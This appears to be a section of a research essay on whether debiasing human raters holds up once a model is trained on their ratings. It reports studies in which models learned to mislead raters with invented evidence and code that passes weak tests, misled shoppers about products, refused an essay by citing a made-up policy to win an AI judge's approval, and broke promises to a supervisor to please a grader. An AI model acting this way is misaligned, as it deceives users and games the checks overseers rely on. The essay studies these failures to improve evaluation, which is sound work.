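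Participants resisted bad advice fairly well. When the model was wrong, 10.3% of those who were right at first switched to a wrong answer. When the model was right, 36.4% of those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer. People who already know the answer can more easily resist bad advice, so this doesn't prove that participants could tell good analysis from bad. They also turned down a lot of good advice. The models were right in 65.0% of cases, and participants would have done better by copying the model every time. A measure that only made them more sceptical would probably have made them less accurate.

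Committing to an answer first may have contributed to this reluctance. The experiment can't show whether it did, or whether anyone's discrimination improved, because everyone answered before seeing the AI's analysis.

Cheng and colleagues focus mainly on what they call rhetorical misalignment, when a model presents information in a way that leads people to worse decisions, even if the information is accurate. Their evidence from people comes from the reasons participants gave for changing their answers. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax had no hearing problem, then changed the answer because the AI mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the reasons the researchers coded, participants seemed to defer to the AI as an authority.

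But participants gave these reasons only after seeing the correct answers. Someone who has learned that switching was a mistake may look for something in the AI's text to blame, while someone whose switch was correct may credit the AI's expertise. As in the choice blindness experiments, people can sincerely give reasons that did not affect their choice.

Participants in the experiment also didn't read the same facts in different wording, so the results can't separate the effect of a model's style from that of its content. Cheng and colleagues compared presentations of the same facts, but used AI models to simulate the decision-makers. To test how wording affects people, they could randomly assign participants to read either the original analysis or a neutral rewrite, and ask for reasons before revealing the answer.

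## Outputs optimised to win the rater's approval

Training on human ratings makes a model more likely to produce whatever raters approved of. A debiasing measure that works on ordinary outputs may therefore stop working once a model has learned from the raters who use it. No study appears to have tested this directly by comparing a language model trained on ratings from people using any of the three measures with one trained on ordinary ratings. The available evidence comes from experiments that trained models on judgments from unaided people, better-informed evaluators or AI judges.

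### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Model outputs change during training in response to raters' judgements, whereas the material in an experiment stays the same however people respond to it. In the anchoring experiment, the experts valued the same Opel whether or not they argued against the price. If a prompt to look for objections leads raters to reject answers without sources, the model will produce more answers with sources, including irrelevant or invented ones. Raters will then be using the prompt on outputs that differ from those it was tested on.

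Experiments also measure success as an average, while training favours the errors that raters are worst at catching. Suppose a model can't answer certain questions correctly, so training can only change how it gets them wrong. At first, 90% of its wrong answers are plain errors and 10% cite a convincing but irrelevant source. Without debiasing, raters accept 40% of the plain errors and 60% of the convincing ones. One debiasing measure lowers acceptance of plain errors only, to 20%. Another lowers acceptance of both kinds by 20 percentage points. On the initial mix, raters accept 24% of wrong answers with the first measure and 22% with the second, but if training makes every wrong answer convincing, they accept 60% and 40%.

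If the reward is the share of raters who accept an answer, training multiplies the odds of a convincing error by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates and λ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the wrong answers raters would accept.

| Raters | Before training | Mild optimisation (λ = 0.2) | Strong optimisation (λ = 0.1) |
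|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| Measure that catches more plain errors | 24% | 38% | 54% |
| Measure that catches more errors of both kinds | 22% | 25% | 29% |

Before training, the two measures look almost equally good. Under strong optimisation, the one that catches only plain errors is worse than no measure, because it widens the gap and so pushes the model harder towards convincing errors. The other keeps its full benefit of 20 points. A trial on ordinary outputs might well not reveal this difference, since only one wrong answer in ten would be of the convincing kind.

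Finally, a reward model learns whatever errors the raters still make. In the earlier shared-bias example, training with λ at 0.1 multiplied the odds of the favoured style by 3.3. Halving the bias through a debiasing measure would reduce that factor to 1.8, but if the developer then halved λ to get more out of training, the factor would return to 3.3. Partly reducing bias makes a given amount of training safer, but more training can cancel the benefit.

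### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show directly that training for approval can make people worse at spotting a model's errors. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people check outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

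Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments on the same task, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the students in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

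| Task and reward | False acceptance | Raters' errors on all outputs | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The outputs hardly became more correct. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and raters' errors by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The same calculation for the first reading model suggests that raters accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which greater leniency alone would not explain. The raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, although they were the same people working to the same time limit.

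Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Raters in the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and their form had a box for reasons. Wen and colleagues had also dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for this task, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. False acceptance still rose by a large amount under these conditions. Because the conditions applied to everyone, the experiment can't show how much they helped, and false acceptance might have been higher without them.

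The raters' written reasons show how a justification requirement can fail. After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence that looked relevant. One rater who accepted a wrong answer supported by made-up figures wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures both misled the rater and supplied a plausible justification for the verdict.

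### A dispute about how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, checked the code and found that the training was less realistic than it had seemed. The software cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the reading model, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models never received the story and could only score whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

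They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time providing the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it did not decline during training as it had with the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

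Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Some rating jobs are like that, but their paper had not mentioned either choice.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with human raters or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions. Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models. The original reading experiment is probably best understood as a test of what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can identify what is true, so training can reward only a convincing presentation. Developers could run into the same problem on questions too hard for both the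 model and its raters.

### Why better judgment should carry over

The case for debiasing raters is that when they are better at telling good outputs from bad, any training method has less rater error to exploit. If raters recognise an invented quotation, for example, a model gains nothing by inventing one.

Wen and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by rewarding the models only for outputs that were actually correct. The models' accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with imperfect rewards. This suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm. However, a debiasing measure would remove only some of those errors, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

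Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to testing a partial improvement. They trained shopping assistants with ratings from an AI model that played the customer. The simulated customer rated the assistant either straight after the conversation or after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then used one of the resulting assistants. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 to 5, and the utility of their purchases. Utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

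| Assistant trained on | Satisfaction straight away | Satisfaction once the outcome was known | Utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings made after seeing the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Improving the evaluator therefore produced a better model, and the benefit persisted through training. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to tell customers that products met their requirements when they did not.

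However, the improved evaluator had information that the other lacked. Accountability and considering the opposite only encourage raters to make better use of what they already know or can look up. People were equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned the outcome, so a warning to be careful probably would not have revealed the difference. The result is better evidence for giving raters sources and test results than for any of the three debiasing measures.

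One set of experiments did change how people judged, and then trained a system on their judgments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. Some learned to judge a route by the points it had collected, and others by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions. Both groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did. Only the second rule led to a system that played well more often, and training on the first group's choices gave comparatively poor results. When people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler, points-based rule still affected their choices.

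Each group in the training experiment had only ten people, and the task involved a vehicle on a grid, which is very different from a chatbot. The researchers were also trying to make judgments fit an algorithm's assumptions rather than remove a bias. Still, the experiment shows that raters can follow instructions better without the trained system improving. A developer who tests a debiasing measure should measure the quality of both the labels and the resulting model.

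### When a checking rule becomes a target

The case against transfer is that training can teach a model to satisfy a predictable rule for checking or justifying ratings. If raters must name a source for every verdict, they will favour outputs with sources more often, and the model will learn to supply sources whether or not they support the answer.

The programming experiment is the clearest example with people. The students checked programs in a sensible way, by writing a few tests and seeing whether each one passed. But the reward had favoured programs that passed simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed the students' new tests too. One student was 100% confident that a program worked because it passed all four of the student's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made the students rely more on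 their tests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one large model's verdicts as correct, trained smaller judges to reproduce them, and trained other models to score well with the smaller judges. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, while others gave the score immediately.

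Models trained against the judges that did not reason soon got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the large model fell. Giving one of these judges a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement with the large model on a fixed set of outputs to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, about the same as the best reasoning judge's 0.89. But models trained against the judge with criteria also learned to exploit it, so agreement on fixed outputs is a poor guide to whether models will learn to exploit a judge in training.

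Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well with the large model, but one of them did so with a trick. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, quoted an invented policy that forbade such essays, and then praised its own refusal. A different AI judge preferred this model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Human raters would presumably notice that they had not received an essay, so this trick wouldn't work on them. But written reasoning only changed which weakness training found and did not stop it from finding one.

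Training can even produce a bias that the raters don't have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI". They had an AI judge rank the answers by quality, then trained the model further on those rankings. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%, although the judge usually preferred the answer without it when the content was otherwise similar. Human raters showed the same pattern, with an answer containing the word beating one without it in 36% of the pairs they ranked and losing to one in 1.3%.

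These raters were right to prefer the better answers, so there was no mistake for accountability or considering the opposite to correct. But a comparison records which answer won, not why. Written reasons could add that information, but only if the reward model learned from them and raters mentioned the features that mattered. The experiment relied on an artificial link between quality and a word, and the bias did not grow when Hahm and colleagues removed that link.

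### Models that respond to what the grader wants

A model might also learn to seek the grader's approval in general, in addition to any particular habits the grader has rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different stages of one training run and had not had safety training.

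A model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

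| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company, changed much less, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

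The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, limits its claims to the tests it used, most of which involved programming. The graders were automated, so it is uncertain whether models would respond to beliefs about human raters in the same way. If they did, a model could start optimising for a debiasing measure before it had trained on any ratings from the people using it. It could learn what raters reward from a published guideline on how they must justify their verdicts, although Højmark and colleagues needed far more than one document to change their models' beliefs.

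It is also unclear how much training for approval makes models more persuasive in general. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models considerably more persuasive in simulated settings, but they trained the models specifically to persuade.

### What decides between the two arguments

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether raters' checks are easier to satisfy with a correct output than with a wrong one. Two simple tests were a poor target because many faulty programs pass them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every available test, an average of 34 per problem, the programs became more correct, because passing all the tests was nearly the same as solving the problem.

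Requiring raters to give only a plausible explanation resembles using the two simple tests, while requiring a calculation that a reviewer can repeat is closer to using the full set. Considering the opposite may create a less predictable target, since different raters will look for different flaws. But if raters use stock objections, a model can learn to answer those in advance. Accountability adds no check itself, so its effect would depend on how it changes raters' behaviour. In the earlier selection model, it could make the chosen outputs worse if it led raters to favour whatever was easiest to defend.

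### An experiment that would test transfer

To test whether a debiasing measure still works after a model has been trained on raters' choices, researchers would need to vary both how people rate and which raters the model has learned from. They could start with one language model and a task with known answers, such as questions about long documents. One group of raters would compare the model's outputs in the ordinary way, and another would compare them using the measure. The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices and optimise a copy of the language model against each reward model. New raters, half of them using the measure, would then accept or reject outputs from the original model and both copies.

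| Outputs from | Rated without the measure | Rated with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Baseline | Does the measure work on ordinary outputs? |
| The model optimised against ordinary raters | How much harm does optimisation do? | Does the measure work as a final check? |
| The model optimised against raters using the measure | Do better ratings produce a better model? | Does the measure still work once a model has adapted to it? |

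The researchers should report how many correct outputs raters accept as well as how many wrong ones, to show whether raters can tell them apart or are just rejecting more of both. They should also report how often each model is right, because a model that makes fewer but more convincing errors may still be an improvement. Both the language model and the reward model should have the full document, to avoid the problems in the reading experiment.

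Detecting a fall in false acceptance from 40% to 30% takes about 350 judgments of wrong outputs per group. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

If half the outputs are wrong, each group must judge about 700 in total. The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, which is false if each rater judges many outputs, because some people are consistently more trusting than others. If each rater makes m judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 wrong outputs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,020 judgments of wrong outputs, from just over 50 raters. Having several people judge the same output would raise the number further.

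Showing that the measure works less well on optimised outputs is even harder because it requires comparing two differences. Suppose the measure lowers false acceptance from 40% to 30% on ordinary outputs but leaves it at 40% on optimised ones. Each of the four groups then needs about 730 independent judgments, or roughly 2,100 if the judgments have the same correlation.

The researchers should repeat the training several times for each group of raters, because one model may by chance develop a trick that another would not, and adding raters doesn't solve this. They should also test the models at several points in training, since a measure that helps under mild optimisation may fail under strong optimisation. Both groups should have the same total rating time. If considering the opposite doubles the time per comparison, the group that rates as usual should make twice as many comparisons.
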